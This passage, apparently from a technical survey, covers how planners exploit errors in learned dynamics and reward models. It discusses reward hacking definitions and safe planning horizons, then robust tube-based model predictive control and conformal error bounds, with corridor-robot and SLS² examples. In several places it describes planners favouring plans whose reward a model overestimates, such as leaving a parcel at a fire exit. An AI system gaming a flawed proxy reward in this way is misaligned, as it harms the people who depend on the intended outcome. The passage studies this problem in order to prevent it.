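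The two problems also differ when the planner has only finitely many policies to choose from. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A learned reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom never reverses the order of any two of the eight possible combinations, although it makes some of them equal. A reward that counts only the attic does reverse some, since the attic alone scores higher than the bedroom and kitchen together. If the robot can also choose at random, the reward that counts the attic and the bedroom reverses some too. For example, cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, scores 0.5 and always cleaning only the kitchen scores 0, but their true values are 0.5 and 1.

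Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies and any true reward, some non-trivial reward function ranks the policies differently without reversing any pair. To find one, they gradually change the true reward into its opposite and stop when two policies first become equal in value. Bhamidipaty and colleagues point out that this requires policies whose visit counts don't all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, making them equal leaves nothing to rank. The theorem also doesn't show that any particular learned reward is safe, as the attic-only reward illustrates.

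There is no corresponding theorem for wrong dynamics. In the task with correct actions, one safe set contains the always-correct policy, the always-wrong one and one that is correct in only one of two states. Every model with any chance of starting in either state ranks these three policies in the same order, so exploitation is impossible. In the glass-door example, two policies are enough for exploitation. Bhamidipaty and colleagues know of no simple test that separates safe finite sets from unsafe ones, and doubt that one exists. This matters because many planners compare only deterministic plans. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, so the main theorem doesn't apply to a planner restricted to them.

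### Exploitable models that still give good plans

A planner can still choose the best policy when its model is exploitable. In the junction example, always turning left has the highest predicted value and is also the best policy in reality. The model ranks many pairs of worse policies in the wrong order, but the planner picks none of those policies.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their own definition. It counts a pair of reward functions as hackable even if training would never find the policy that is better under the true reward, such as one that solves climate change when the agent is learning to wash dishes. They still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and "so cannot be safely optimized". This goes further than their theorem, which proves only that some change of policy would raise predicted reward and lower true reward. The theorem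 doesn't give the size of the loss or the chance that a search ends at such a policy.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a definition of reward hacking that is closer to what planners do. It assumes a base policy, such as typical human driving, and a learned reward that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the learned reward earns less true reward than the base policy. This weaker definition allows positive results. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its own assumptions, that the optimal policy for a repaired reward function does at least as well as the reference policy.

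### The safe horizon

Bhamidipaty and colleagues also weaken their definition by ignoring small reversals. A model is ε-exploitable if there are two policies such that the first's predicted value is more than ε higher than the second's, but its real value is more than ε lower.

Let δ be the model's worst total variation error, which is the largest share of probability it assigns to the wrong next states for any state and action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no set of policies makes the model ε-exploitable as long as the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) is at most

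H(ε, δ) = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the square root is 20 and the safe horizon is (2 + 20)/2 = 11 steps. With ε = 0.1 and the same δ, the safe horizon is about 3.7 steps. A simpler rule, slightly stricter than necessary, is to keep the horizon below √(ε/δ), which gives 10 steps for ε = 1 and 3.2 for ε = 0.1. Doubling the horizon for a given ε therefore requires a model about four times as accurate.

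| Worst-case error δ | Safe horizon, ε = 0.1 | Safe horizon, ε = 1 | Smallest ε guaranteed at a horizon of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 90.8 |
| 0.01 | 3.7 | 11 | 49.7 |
| 0.001 | 10.6 | 32.6 | 9.0 |
| 0.0001 | 32.2 | 101 | 1.0 |

A fixed ε is stricter at longer horizons, because the largest possible return equals the horizon. If the tolerance is instead a tenth of the largest return, the safe horizon is about 12 steps at δ = 0.01 and 112 steps at δ = 0.001, so it grows almost in proportion to 1/δ.

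The formula comes from the simulation lemma, which limits how far a policy's predicted value can be from its real one. At each step, the model and reality agree on at least a share 1 − δ of the probability. After t steps they still agree on at least (1 − δ)^t, so the expected rewards at that step differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^t. Adding up the discounted differences, with h for the effective horizon, gives a maximum error of

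B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ).

At h = 11 and δ = 0.01, this is 11 − 11/1.1 = 1. If the two rankings put two policies in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than ε, the policies' errors would add up to more than 2ε, so at least one would exceed ε. This can't happen if B is at most ε.

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) introduced the simulation lemma to work out how often an agent must visit a state before it can trust its estimates there. A later standard version bounds the error by δh(h − 1) when the rewards are known. At h = 100 and δ = 0.02 this bound is 198, although no return can exceed 100. The bound is so loose because the standard proof counts another δ of misplaced probability at every step, even after all the probability has been misplaced. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) avoids this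 by tracking the remaining overlap, which gives the formula for B and lowers the bound to 66.

No better formula exists without further assumptions. For example, suppose a robot on a ledge earns a point per step until it falls. One gait never falls and the other has a 1% chance of falling at each step, but the model swaps these probabilities. At a horizon of 11, the safe gait is actually worth 11 and the risky one 10, while the model predicts 10 for the safe gait and 11 for the risky one. The gap between the gaits is exactly 1 point, and any longer horizon makes it larger.

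The bound is pessimistic for most models. Bhamidipaty and colleagues used random search to find two exploitable models, with errors of 0.81 and 0.64. At a horizon of 10, their largest measured reversals were 0.66 and 4.35 points, against bounds of 8.79 and 8.52. The measurements cover only policies that use the same mix of actions in every state, so other policies might produce larger reversals.

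The definition also misses large losses when the predicted values are nearly equal. Suppose the model predicts a 1% chance of falling per step for the safe gait and 0.99% for another gait, whose real chance is 1.99%. At a horizon of 11, the planner picks the second gait because its predicted value is 10.01, compared with 10.00 for the safe gait. Its real value is 9.17, so the planner loses 1.8 points, even though the model is not 1-exploitable. The simulation lemma still limits this kind of loss. The first section's argument for uniform error bounds, which Lobel and Parr also use, shows that the planner loses at most 2B, or 2 points here, however many policies it compares.

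### Shorter planning when data are scarce

A shorter horizon limits the damage from model errors, but the planner then neglects later rewards. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues studied this trade-off in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015) by letting the planner use a smaller discount factor than the task's own. They showed that the loss from neglecting later rewards is at most the difference between the two effective horizons times the largest reward. Adding this to 2B gives a limit on the total loss. The table shows this limit for a task with a true horizon of 100 steps, where the largest possible return is 100.

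| Planning horizon | Later rewards neglected | Model error, δ = 0.01 | Total, δ = 0.01 | Total, δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| 11 | 89 | 2 | 91 | 89 |
| 42 | 58 | 24 | 82 | 61 |
| 100 | 0 | 99 | 99 | 18 |

The best guarantee comes from planning about 42 steps ahead when the error is 0.01, and over the full horizon when it is 0.001. The 11-step safe horizon is a poor choice for this task because its guarantee covers only value discounted over 11 steps. A ranking of two policies that is correct over 11 steps may be wrong over 100.

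Jiang and colleagues explain that a short planning horizon helps by limiting overfitting. If only the immediate reward counts and there are no ties, the same policy is optimal whatever the dynamics. As the horizon grows, more policies are optimal under at least one possible set of dynamics, so errors in the data can lead the planner to choose a bad policy in more ways. With ten states and two actions, the number of these potentially optimal policies eventually reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 deterministic policies.

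They tested this on 1,000 random MDPs of that size with a true discount factor of 0.99. With 5 to 50 recorded trajectories of ten steps each, the best planning discount averaged below about 0.65, an effective horizon of less than three steps, and it rose with the amount of data. They found a similar pattern in Monte Carlo tree search with an exact simulator, where an intermediate search depth earned the most reward and the best depth grew with the number of simulations. Running too few simulations apparently causes the same problem as using an inaccurate model.

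In practice, planners need far less data to benefit from looking beyond the next step than the theory suggests. When Arumugam and colleagues calculated Jiang and colleagues' bound for these random MDPs, the best discount factor according to the bound was 0 with fewer than about 50,000 samples of each state-action pair, and the full 0.99 with more than about 900,000. Jiang and colleagues' experiments had at most about 25 samples of each pair on average, yet discount factors well above 0 already did best. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2024) derives a tighter bound for fairly accurate models by accounting for how much actions affect later states. For example, if today's recommendation doesn't change which customer arrives tomorrow, planning one step ahead loses nothing. But the bound still depends on the real dynamics, which the planner doesn't know.

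Cross-validation is a practical way to choose the horizon. Jiang and colleagues split the data into three parts, planned with a model trained on two of them, and evaluated the resulting policy in a model trained on the third. The discount factor that did best in these tests was close to the best fixed choice at every amount of data. This method does not require a value for δ. It gives good results on average but does not guarantee them, and small validation sets bias the estimates.

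### Finding the worst-case error

To get a guarantee from the safe horizon, we need a value for δ, and a single wrong prediction can determine that value. If the model assigns probability 1 to a glass door being open when it is closed, δ is 1 even if every other prediction is perfect. The safe horizon for ε = 1 is then only two steps, the same as for a model that is wrong everywhere.

Testing can miss such mistakes, especially where data are sparse. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) proposes that world models' errors concentrate in the states and actions that the training data cover least. For a single state-action pair, ruling out a 1% chance of one particular unpredicted outcome with 95% confidence takes 299 trials in which that outcome never occurs. For a million pairs, the same overall confidence takes about 1,700 such trials of each,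 or 1.7 billion in total.

Planners can also use a different horizon in each state. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trains an estimator of how much model error accumulates around each state, and shortens the horizon where the estimate is high. A robot could then plan far ahead in a familiar corridor and only a few steps ahead near the glass doors. Adapting the horizon made policy learning more efficient in experiments, but the learned error estimates may be too low in unfamiliar places.

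Total variation also ignores how far apart two states are. If a model predicts a single next position and is off by a millimeter, it has put all the probability on the wrong state, so δ is 1. δ is also 1 for the latent world models in the previous section, which predict one latent state and almost never get it exactly right. The finite-state theorem doesn't formally cover these models, and applying its formula to them would limit planning to about two steps for ε = 1. Control engineers instead measure error as a distance, so being off by a millimeter counts as a small error.

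## Robust model predictive control with a known error bound

Robust model predictive control uses a known bound on prediction error to guarantee that the robot stays within limits on quantities such as position, speed or temperature. It does this by constraint tightening, which means planning with stricter limits than the real ones. It does not guarantee a high reward.

### A corridor with a ten-centimeter error

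Suppose the parcel robot drives along a corridor, and x is its distance from the center line in meters, with positive numbers to the right. At each step, the robot shifts sideways by u, and an unknown error w is added:

x⁺ = x + u + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1, |x| ≤ 1 and |u| ≤ 0.5.

x⁺ is the position one step later. The robot touches a wall if |x| exceeds 1, and it can steer at most half a meter per step. The uncertainty set contains every w from −0.1 to 0.1. Since w may depend on the robot's position and steering, it can represent model error as well as wheel slip. For example, if the motor also delivered up to 10% more or less than commanded, the bound would rise from 0.1 to 0.15.

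An ordinary MPC planner ignores w. If the predicted reward is highest next to the right wall, the planner steers to x = 1, and any slip to the right causes a collision. The planner then can't find an acceptable plan, because every new plan starts outside the limits. Chisci, Rossiter and Zappa (2001), in *Systems with persistent disturbances*, showed how stricter limits prevent both problems for every error within the bound, as long as an acceptable plan exists at the start.

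### The nominal plan and the tube around it

A fixed margin of ten centimeters would not be enough, because errors add up over several steps. The robot therefore needs feedback that corrects them along the way. The planner chooses a nominal plan, which is the path the robot would follow without any error. If z is the nominal position and v the nominal steering, then z⁺ = z + v. The robot steers by

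u = v − 0.5·(x − z),

so it follows the plan and also corrects half of its current deviation from it. Substituting this into the equation for x⁺ shows that the deviation e = x − z follows e⁺ = 0.5e + w. If the deviation is at most 0.2, halving it leaves at most 0.1 and the new error adds at most 0.1, so it is again at most 0.2. The band of positions within 0.2 of the nominal plan is called a tube.

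| Steps ahead | Largest deviation without feedback | Position limit left for the plan | Largest deviation with feedback | Position limit left for the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.175 | 0.825 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.194 | 0.806 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.1998 | 0.8002 |

Without feedback, the possible error grows to fill the whole corridor in ten steps. With feedback, the planner can use a horizon of any length if it keeps the nominal position within 0.8. It must also keep the nominal steering within 0.4, because correcting a deviation of 0.2 can require another 0.1 of steering.

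If the planner heads for the right wall again, it now steers to a nominal position of 0.8 in two steps. Even if every error pushes the robot 0.1 to the right, its positions are 0.5, 0.95, 0.975 and 0.9875, which approach the limit of 1 but never pass it.

A larger error bound leaves less room for the nominal plan. With |w| ≤ 0.5, the tube extends 1 meter to each side and the corrections need all of the steering, so the nominal plan can only stay on the center line. If the error could exceed 0.5, no controller could guarantee safety, because a steady push to one side would be stronger than the robot's largest correction.

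The tube's width also depends on the feedback. Correcting the whole deviation at each step would shrink the tube to 0.1 without using more steering in the worst case. *A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control* (Raković and Mayne, 2005) shows how to compute a feedback rule that keeps the tube small for systems with several interacting variables. In its example of an object with a position and a speed, the error is about a quarter of each state limit, and the resulting tube takes up half of each state limit and 37% of the available control. Planning takes only slightly more computation than in ordinary MPC, because the tube is computed in advance.

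### Why a stronger search cannot break the limits

The argument for safety has four steps.

1. The robot starts within 0.2 of the nominal position.
2. If it is within 0.2 at one step, it is within 0.2 at the next, whatever error occurs.
3. The nominal position is within 0.8, so the real position is within 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.
4. The nominal steering is within 0.4 and the correction within 0.1, so the real steering is within 0.5.

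None of these steps uses the predicted reward or depends on how the planner found its plan. Raković and Mayne state their result for the optimal plan and add that a similar result holds for any plan that meets the tightened limits. A planner that compares ten million plans therefore chooses from the same safe set as one that compares ten. The search may well pick the plan for which the model's error is most harmful, but the tube already allows for that error.

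The planner could even use the cross-entropy method if it discarded every candidate that broke the tightened limits. The average of the best remaining candidates would also meet the limits, because the dynamics are linear and each limit is an interval.

The penalties on unfamiliar or inconsistent plans in earlier sections offer weaker protection than hard constraints. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff et al., 2021) distinguishes hard constraints, which always hold, from constraints that hold with a given probability and from soft constraints, which only add a penalty to the objective. A high enough predicted reward can outweigh a penalty, and a longer search is more likely to find a plan with such a reward. A hard constraint rules out every plan that breaks it, however high the predicted reward.

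### Making sure that a next plan exists

The four steps cover a robot that follows one plan to its end. But an MPC planner replans after every step, and the guarantee lapses if at some point no plan meets the tightened limits. Recursive feasibility means that if an acceptable plan exists now, one will also exist at the next step.

This property can fail when the horizon is short. Suppose the robot drives toward a wall at 2 meters per second and can brake at 0.5 meters per second squared, so it needs 4 meters to stop. A planner that looks two seconds ahead may accept a plan that ends one meter from the wall with the robot still moving at 2 meters per second. Every position in the plan is within the limits, but the robot can't avoid a crash after the plan ends.

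Robust MPC therefore requires each plan to end in a terminal set, a set of states from which a simple fixed rule can keep the system within its limits forever. For the braking robot, the set could contain all states in which the robot is stationary and away from the wall. In the corridor example, every nominal position within 0.8 qualifies, because the rule "don't steer" leaves the nominal position unchanged.

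In *Robust model predictive control of constrained linear systems with bounded disturbances* (Mayne, Seron and Raković, 2005), the planner also chooses the nominal starting position, as long as the real position is inside the tube around it. After one step, the robot is still within 0.2 of the old plan's next nominal position, so the planner can reuse the rest of the old plan and add one step of the terminal rule at the end. The resulting plan is acceptable, and the robot can execute it if the search finds nothing better or runs out of time.

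Chisci, Rossiter and Zappa's version starts each nominal plan at the robot's measured position and tightens the limits gradually, as in the last column of the table. Suppose the old plan had a nominal position of 0.85 two steps ahead, the most it allowed. The robot then takes one step, and an error pushes it 0.1 to the right. Feedback halves the effect by the following step, so the predicted position there becomes 0.9, which is the limit now that it is only one step ahead. The same holds for later positions, because each limit loosens by exactly the amount that one error can shift the plan. A position of 0.825 three steps ahead, for example, becomes 0.825 + 0.025 = 0.85, the limit for two steps ahead.

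In *Receding-Horizon Control of Constrained Uncertain Linear Systems with Disturbances*, Chisci, Falugi and Zappa (2002) also consider a less strict rule, which only requires the next state to stay in a set from which safe control remains possible. This lets the controller start from more states. The state still never leaves the limits, but it may no longer settle down, and in one of their examples it keeps cycling.

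Their planner optimizes performance under the nominal model, not the worst possible error. Optimizing for the worst case takes more computation, and Chisci, Falugi and Zappa argue that it is often unrealistic when engineers know which model is most likely. Tube-based methods still guarantee some performance, but unlike the safety argument, this guarantee requires extra conditions on the objective. If the corridor robot's goal is the center line and its cost function is suitable, its nominal position converges to 0 and its real position converges to within 0.2 of 0.

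### Planning with a learned model while a simpler one secures safety

Safety doesn't depend on the objective, so the planner can use a learned model to compute the objective. *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control* (Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2011) uses two models of the same system. The nominal model is linear and has a known error bound, while the learned model adds a correction that statistical methods update during operation. Both models receive the same control inputs. The planner minimizes the objective using the learned model's predictions, but checks the tightened limits with the nominal model.

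Suppose a draft in the corridor pushes the robot 0.08 to the right at every step, and the robot's target is x = 0.6. If the planner has only the nominal model and corrects the whole deviation at every step, the robot settles at 0.68, because the draft pushes it again after each correction. With a learned model that predicts the draft, the planner can steer 0.08 to the left at each step and keep the robot at 0.6.

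Now suppose the learned model wrongly predicts a push of 0.5 to the left. To compensate, the planner steers as far right as the limits allow, to a nominal position of 0.9 one step ahead. The draft then takes the robot to 0.98. It stays there and never hits the wall, but it is 38 centimeters from its target and 2 centimeters from the limit.

Aswani and colleagues prove that if an acceptable plan exists at the start, the system stays within its limits and an acceptable plan exists at every later step. The result holds for any learned model and any cost function, including one from a faulty learned reward model. The proof requires the nominal model's error to stay within the known bound for every allowed state and input.

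Applying the limits to the learned model instead would require a wider tube unless engineers had a separate bound on its accuracy. The learned model is usually more accurate, but its correction could be wrong, and engineers would have to allow for that on top of the nominal model's error. If corrections in the corridor could be as large as 0.1, the worst-case error would double to 0.2 and the tube would widen to 0.4.

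If the data eventually cover all states and inputs densely enough and the learning method is suitable, the controller's actions converge to those of an MPC planner that uses the true dynamics. Safety doesn't depend on this convergence, so the controller can operate safely before it has learned much.

### Buildings and a quadrotor

Aswani and colleagues used the method to heat and cool a room on the Berkeley campus. It used thermostat readings to estimate how much heat came from people, equipment and sunlight. The method used up to 30% less energy than the existing thermostat control on warm days and up to 70% less on cooler ones. A variant saved an average of 1.5 megawatt-hours a day in a seven-floor university building.

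These savings came from both planning ahead and learning, and the comparison with existing controls doesn't separate their effects. The savings also provide little evidence about safety, because a room that gets slightly too warm is a mild failure.

Flights with a quadrotor, a four-rotor helicopter, came closer to testing the guarantee. Near the ground, air flow changes the rotors' thrust in ways that are hard to model, so the controller learned corrections in flight. The researchers then deliberately made the learning algorithm unstable so that it learned wrong corrections, and the controller still kept the quadrotor from crashing into the ground. In *Learning-based model predictive control on a quadrotor* (Bouffard, Aswani and Tomlin, 2012), the quadrotor also caught a ball whose path it didn't know in advance. These flights show that the method can work on real hardware, but they don't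 measure how often it fails.

Computing time limited how far ahead the quadrotor could plan. Its model had ten state variables and three inputs, and the controller had to issue a command every 25 milliseconds. In *Practical Comparison of Optimization Algorithms for Learning-Based MPC with Linear Models*, Aswani, Bouffard and colleagues (2014) timed their own solver in simulations on the type of processor the quadrotor carried. It took 20 milliseconds to compute a ten-step plan and 30 milliseconds to compute a fifteen-step plan. With that solver, the quadrotor could therefore plan only about a quarter of a second ahead, although other solvers were faster on short plans.

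### A bound for every state the planner can reach

The safety guarantee depends on the error bound being correct. Aswani and colleagues call the assumption of a bound mild, because a continuous error over a limited range of states and inputs always has one. But engineers also need to know its value. For a simulated jet-engine compressor, they derived most of the bound from known equations and added a "subjectively-chosen" safety margin for numerical errors. A model learned entirely from data may have no such equations to derive a bound from.

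As the first section noted, no finite set of tests can establish an error bound without further assumptions. Zanon and Gros (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC*, call this a fundamental limitation of every robust method. The next section covers bounds estimated from data under such assumptions.

If the error bound fails in even a few places, the strength of the search matters again. Suppose a sloping strip of floor to the right of x = 0.7 pushes the robot 0.3 to the right, but engineers tested the robot only near the center line, where no error exceeded 0.1. A plan that stays near the center line avoids the strip. But if the predicted reward rises toward the right wall, a thorough search chooses a nominal position of 0.8, and the first push moves the robot from there to 1.1. A weaker search might have stopped at a plan that avoids the strip.

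A small mistake in the bound has milder consequences here. If errors can reach 0.12 instead of 0.1 and the robot keeps following its nominal plan, the deviation can reach 0.24, so the robot passes the limit by at most 4 centimeters.

The controller must also know the current state. When it measures its position with a bounded error, Aswani and colleagues add that error to the uncertainty set, which widens the tube.

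### Wider margins and nonlinear systems

A single error bound for all states is often much larger than the error in most of them. In *Adaptive Robust Model Predictive Control with Matched and Unmatched Uncertainty*, Sinha, Harrison and colleagues (2021) argue that methods based on such a bound are often overcautious, or fail to find any acceptable plan when the error is large. Their controller cancels the part of the error that it can predict and counteract, so the tube only has to cover the rest.

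Suppose 0.08 of the corridor's error bound comes from a draft that varies with position, and 0.02 comes from random slipping. If the robot knows the draft everywhere to within 0.01 and steers against it, the remaining error is at most 0.03. The tube shrinks from 0.2 to 0.06, and the planner can use positions up to 0.94 instead of 0.8. The steering limit falls only slightly, from 0.4 to 0.39.

Many systems can't cancel an error directly; a quadrotor, for example, has to tilt before it can resist a sideways gust. The method by Sinha and colleagues also assumes that the unknown part of the dynamics is a weighted sum of known functions, and its guarantee holds only with a chosen probability. For tasks that a system repeats, *Iterative Learning Predictive Control for Constrained Uncertain Systems* (Zuliani, Balta and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that narrows the uncertainty set after each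 trial, so the limits become less strict. This method requires knowing in advance how fast the error can change from one state to another. Both groups tested their methods only in simulation.

Nonlinear systems are harder, because the same feedback may shrink deviations in one state and enlarge them in another. Engineers can treat the nonlinear part as an error of a linear model, but this makes the uncertainty set larger. Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, tighten the limits for a nonlinear model directly. They assume that some feedback brings nearby trajectories together at a known minimum rate, that small changes in the input have limited effects, and that the error bound is small enough. The margin then grows as

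ε·(1 + r + r² + …),

where ε is the margin for a single step and r, which is below 1, is the share of a deviation that remains after each step. With ε = 0.1 and r = 0.5, the sum approaches 0.2, as in the corridor.

If engineers can't show that deviations shrink, they may only know that each one grows by at most some factor per step. With a factor of 1.2 in the corridor, the possible deviation is 0.99 after six steps, which leaves almost no room for a plan, and 1.29 after seven. Xu, Zhi and colleagues (2026) explain in *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control* that this is a particular problem for learned models that predict from a history of past states. The standard bound for such models grows at least in proportion to the number of steps and can quickly rule out every acceptable plan. The researchers instead set the margins from observed prediction errors, which reduced an MPC planner's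 temperature violations by 99.4% in a simulated home.

### Wrong goals and wrong limits

Brunke and colleagues note that the dynamics, the objective and the constraints may each be partly unknown, and that any safety guarantee depends on the assumptions built into the problem. Tube-based MPC allows for errors in the dynamics but takes the constraints as given. If the constraints describe only the walls, the robot may hit a person standing 70 centimeters to the right of the center line without violating any constraint.

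The guarantee also doesn't cover errors in the learned reward model. Among the plans that meet the tightened limits, the search still favors those whose reward the model overestimates. For example, if the model gives full credit for a parcel left in front of a fire exit, the planner can find a route that leaves it there while keeping the robot well away from the walls, and a stronger search is more likely to find one. Planning for the worst case over a set of possible rewards addresses this problem, but engineers then need a set that contains the true reward.

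## Robust control from camera images with error bounds estimated from data

A tube protects a robot only if the error bound used to build it is correct. For a robot that steers by camera and plans in latent states, engineers can't derive that bound from physical laws, so they have to estimate it from recorded transitions. Every method of estimating it assumes something about errors that are not yet in the data.

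### Three ways to estimate a bound

Set membership estimation starts from a known limit on the random part of the error and discards every model that contradicts the data. Suppose the corridor robot's motor multiplies each steering command u by an unknown factor b, so that x⁺ = x + b·u + w, and the slip w never exceeds 0.1 in either direction. If the robot moves 0.48 after a command of 0.5, the motor contributed between 0.38 and 0.58, so b lies between 0.76 and 1.16. If it moves 0.57 after a second command of 0.5, b lies between 0.94 and 1.34. Only values from 0.94 to 1.16 fit both observations.

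As long as the limit on slips holds, the set contains the true b, whatever commands the planner chose. If the limit is wrong, the set can exclude the true b without any warning. For example, if the true b is 1, a single slip of 0.12 makes the robot move 0.62 and narrows the range to between 1.04 and 1.16, which excludes the true value.

*Learning the Uncertainty Sets of Linear Control Systems via Set Membership* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proves how fast such sets shrink for linear systems. If the slips are random and sometimes come close to their limit, and the commands vary enough, the width of the set after T steps is roughly proportional to 1/T, while the error bound for ordinary least squares is proportional to 1/√T. A hundred times more data therefore makes the set about a hundred times narrower but shrinks the least-squares bound only about tenfold. However, the bound for set membership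 gets worse faster as the number of variables grows. The method also needs equations of known form, in this case linear, which a neural network that predicts latent states doesn't provide.

Gaussian-process regression assumes that the unknown function is smooth instead of relying on known equations. It predicts the function from measured points and gives each prediction a standard deviation σ, which is small near the measurements and large far from them. If the measurements are exact and the function's norm (a measure of how large and wiggly it is) is at most B, the prediction error is at most B·σ. With noisy measurements, the multiplier on σ is larger, and the error bound holds with a chosen probability.

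In the most common version of the method, with one exact measurement and a σ of 1 far from any data, σ is 0.10 at a tenth of a length scale from the measurement and 0.80 at a full length scale. The length scale is the distance over which the function typically varies. With B = 2, the band is ±0.2 at the first distance and ±1.6 at the second. Glass doors break the assumption. A function that jumps by 1 within a hundredth of the length scale has a norm of at least 100, so a band computed with B = 2 would be far too narrow. B cannot be determined from data alone, because the jump may lie between two measured points.

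Conformal prediction bounds a trained model's error without requiring equations or smoothness. Engineers set aside some transitions for calibration, compute the model's error on each, and use one of the largest errors as the bound. The method assumes that the calibration transitions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank. With nine calibration errors, the new error is the largest of the ten with probability 1/10, so the largest calibration error bounds it 90% of the time.

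If their assumptions hold, set membership and Gaussian-process bounds cover all states and actions at once, so they remain valid however extensively a planner searches. A conformal bound covers only one new transition, obtained in the same way as the calibration transitions, so it may not hold for actions the planner finds by searching.

### Calibrating a bound for twenty steps

Suppose an operator accepts a 10% chance that the error exceeds its bound at least once in a 20-step plan. The chance of this happening is at most the sum of the chances at each step, so limiting the chance at each step to 10%/20 = 0.5% is enough.

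With n calibration errors sorted in increasing order, the bound is the error in position (n + 1) × 0.995, rounded up. For n = 199 this is position 199, the largest error. For n = 198 it is also position 199, which doesn't exist, so the bound is infinite and no plan is acceptable. The 20-step plan therefore needs at least 199 transitions, and a 100-step plan with the same overall budget needs at least 999. With 1,999 transitions, the bound for the 20-step plan is the tenth-largest error, which depends less on a single extreme observation.

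The 0.5% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. A particular set may happen to contain only small errors. With 199 independent transitions, there is a 13% to 14% chance that the true miss rate is above 1%, twice the budget. With 1,999, that chance is about 0.5%. Transitions from the same drive are not independent, because a wet floor, for example, affects every step. 200 steps from two drives therefore give much less information than 200 steps from separate drives.

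### From an image to a robust plan

*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) combines conformal calibration with robust MPC in a system called SLS². An encoder compresses each camera image to a few numbers: 5 for Reacher, a two-joint arm, and 12 for two tasks in which arms move a cube or a rope. The latent state also includes the change in these numbers since the previous image, which indicates speed. On Reacher without safety constraints, the planner succeeded 83.5% of the time with these states, but 1% of the time with a model that used a two-image history instead. Training on one-step rather than five-step predictions lowered success to 24.5%.

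The calibrated error set is an ellipsoid, since a model may predict some latent numbers much better than others. If e is the prediction error and Σ a covariance matrix that describes the usual errors, the score is

r = eᵀ Σ⁻¹ e.

For two uncorrelated numbers with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3, an error of (0.2, 0.3) has a score of (0.2/0.1)² + (0.3/0.3)² = 5. Conformal calibration picks a threshold q for this score. With q = 9, the ellipsoid extends three standard deviations in each direction, or 0.3 and 0.9. On Reacher, a neural network predicts Σ for each state and action. On Cube and Rope, Nath and colleagues used the same Σ for every state and action, so the error set does not grow where the model is less accurate.

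A larger ellipsoid, the in-domain set, contains about 90% of the latent states in the calibration data. The planner must keep its entire tube inside this set.

Walls and obstacles have no coordinates in latent space, so a learned constraint checker has to detect them. It scores each latent state, with positive scores for safe states. Nath and colleagues trained it on rendered images that the simulator had labeled as safe or unsafe, so the robot didn't have to crash to produce examples. They then raised the passing score from 0 to a threshold η, which they set using held-out unsafe images so that a new unsafe image passes only with a small probability picked in advance.

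The last component, system level synthesis (SLS), computes the tube. The corridor robot corrected half of its deviation at every step, so one slip of 0.1 left it 0.1 off its plan one step later, 0.05 after two steps and 0.025 after three. Instead of starting from a feedback rule, SLS lets the planner choose these responses directly, as long as they are consistent with the model:

Φˢ(k+1, j) = A·Φˢ(k, j) + B·Φᵘ(k, j).

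Here Φˢ(k, j) and Φᵘ(k, j) are the effects of an error at step j on the state and the action at step k. A and B describe how the predicted next state responds to small changes in the state or the action. The margin for each constraint is the sum of the effects of all earlier errors on that constraint.

In the corridor, the margin three steps ahead is 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.175 with half corrections and 0.1 with full ones. A planner that optimizes the route and the responses together can correct firmly before a narrow passage and steer less elsewhere. For a given route, the equations are linear in the responses, so the responses are much easier to optimize than feedback gains. Nath and colleagues compute them in parallel on a graphics processor.

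By their theorem, if the errors are exchangeable with the calibration errors, the latent states and actions stay inside their tubes for the whole plan with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem doesn't account for the constraint checker's separate miss rate. The proof also linearizes the neural network near the plan without adding a margin for its curvature. The optimization has no terminal set, so nothing ensures that an acceptable plan will still exist at the next step.

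### Violations in three simulated tasks

Nath and colleagues tested SLS² on about 35 random starts and goals per task. On Reacher, the arm had to keep its second joint out of a range of angles. On Cube, the gripper had to stay below 9 centimeters while moving a cube it already held. On Rope, two arms had to carry a rope over an obstacle shaped like a speed bump.

One baseline, a latent safety filter, checks each action proposed by an ordinary planner and switches to a backup policy if a learned value function predicts that the action will lead to failure. Another, Latent Policy Barrier, penalizes predicted states that are far from safe training states. Each cell of the table gives the share of trials with a violation, followed by the share that reached the goal without one.

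| Method | Reacher | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLS² | 0% / 100% | 5.7% / 94.3% | 0% / 88.6% |
| Same constraints and in-domain set, no tubes | 0% / 97.2% | 69.4% / 27.8% | 30.6% / 61.1% |
| Same constraints only | 0% / 97.2% | 75.0% / 22.2% | 22.2% / 69.4% |
| Latent safety filter | 0% / 100% | 100% / 0% | 62.9% / 37.1% |
| Latent Policy Barrier | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 42.9% / 57.1% |
| No constraints | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 45.7% / 54.3% |

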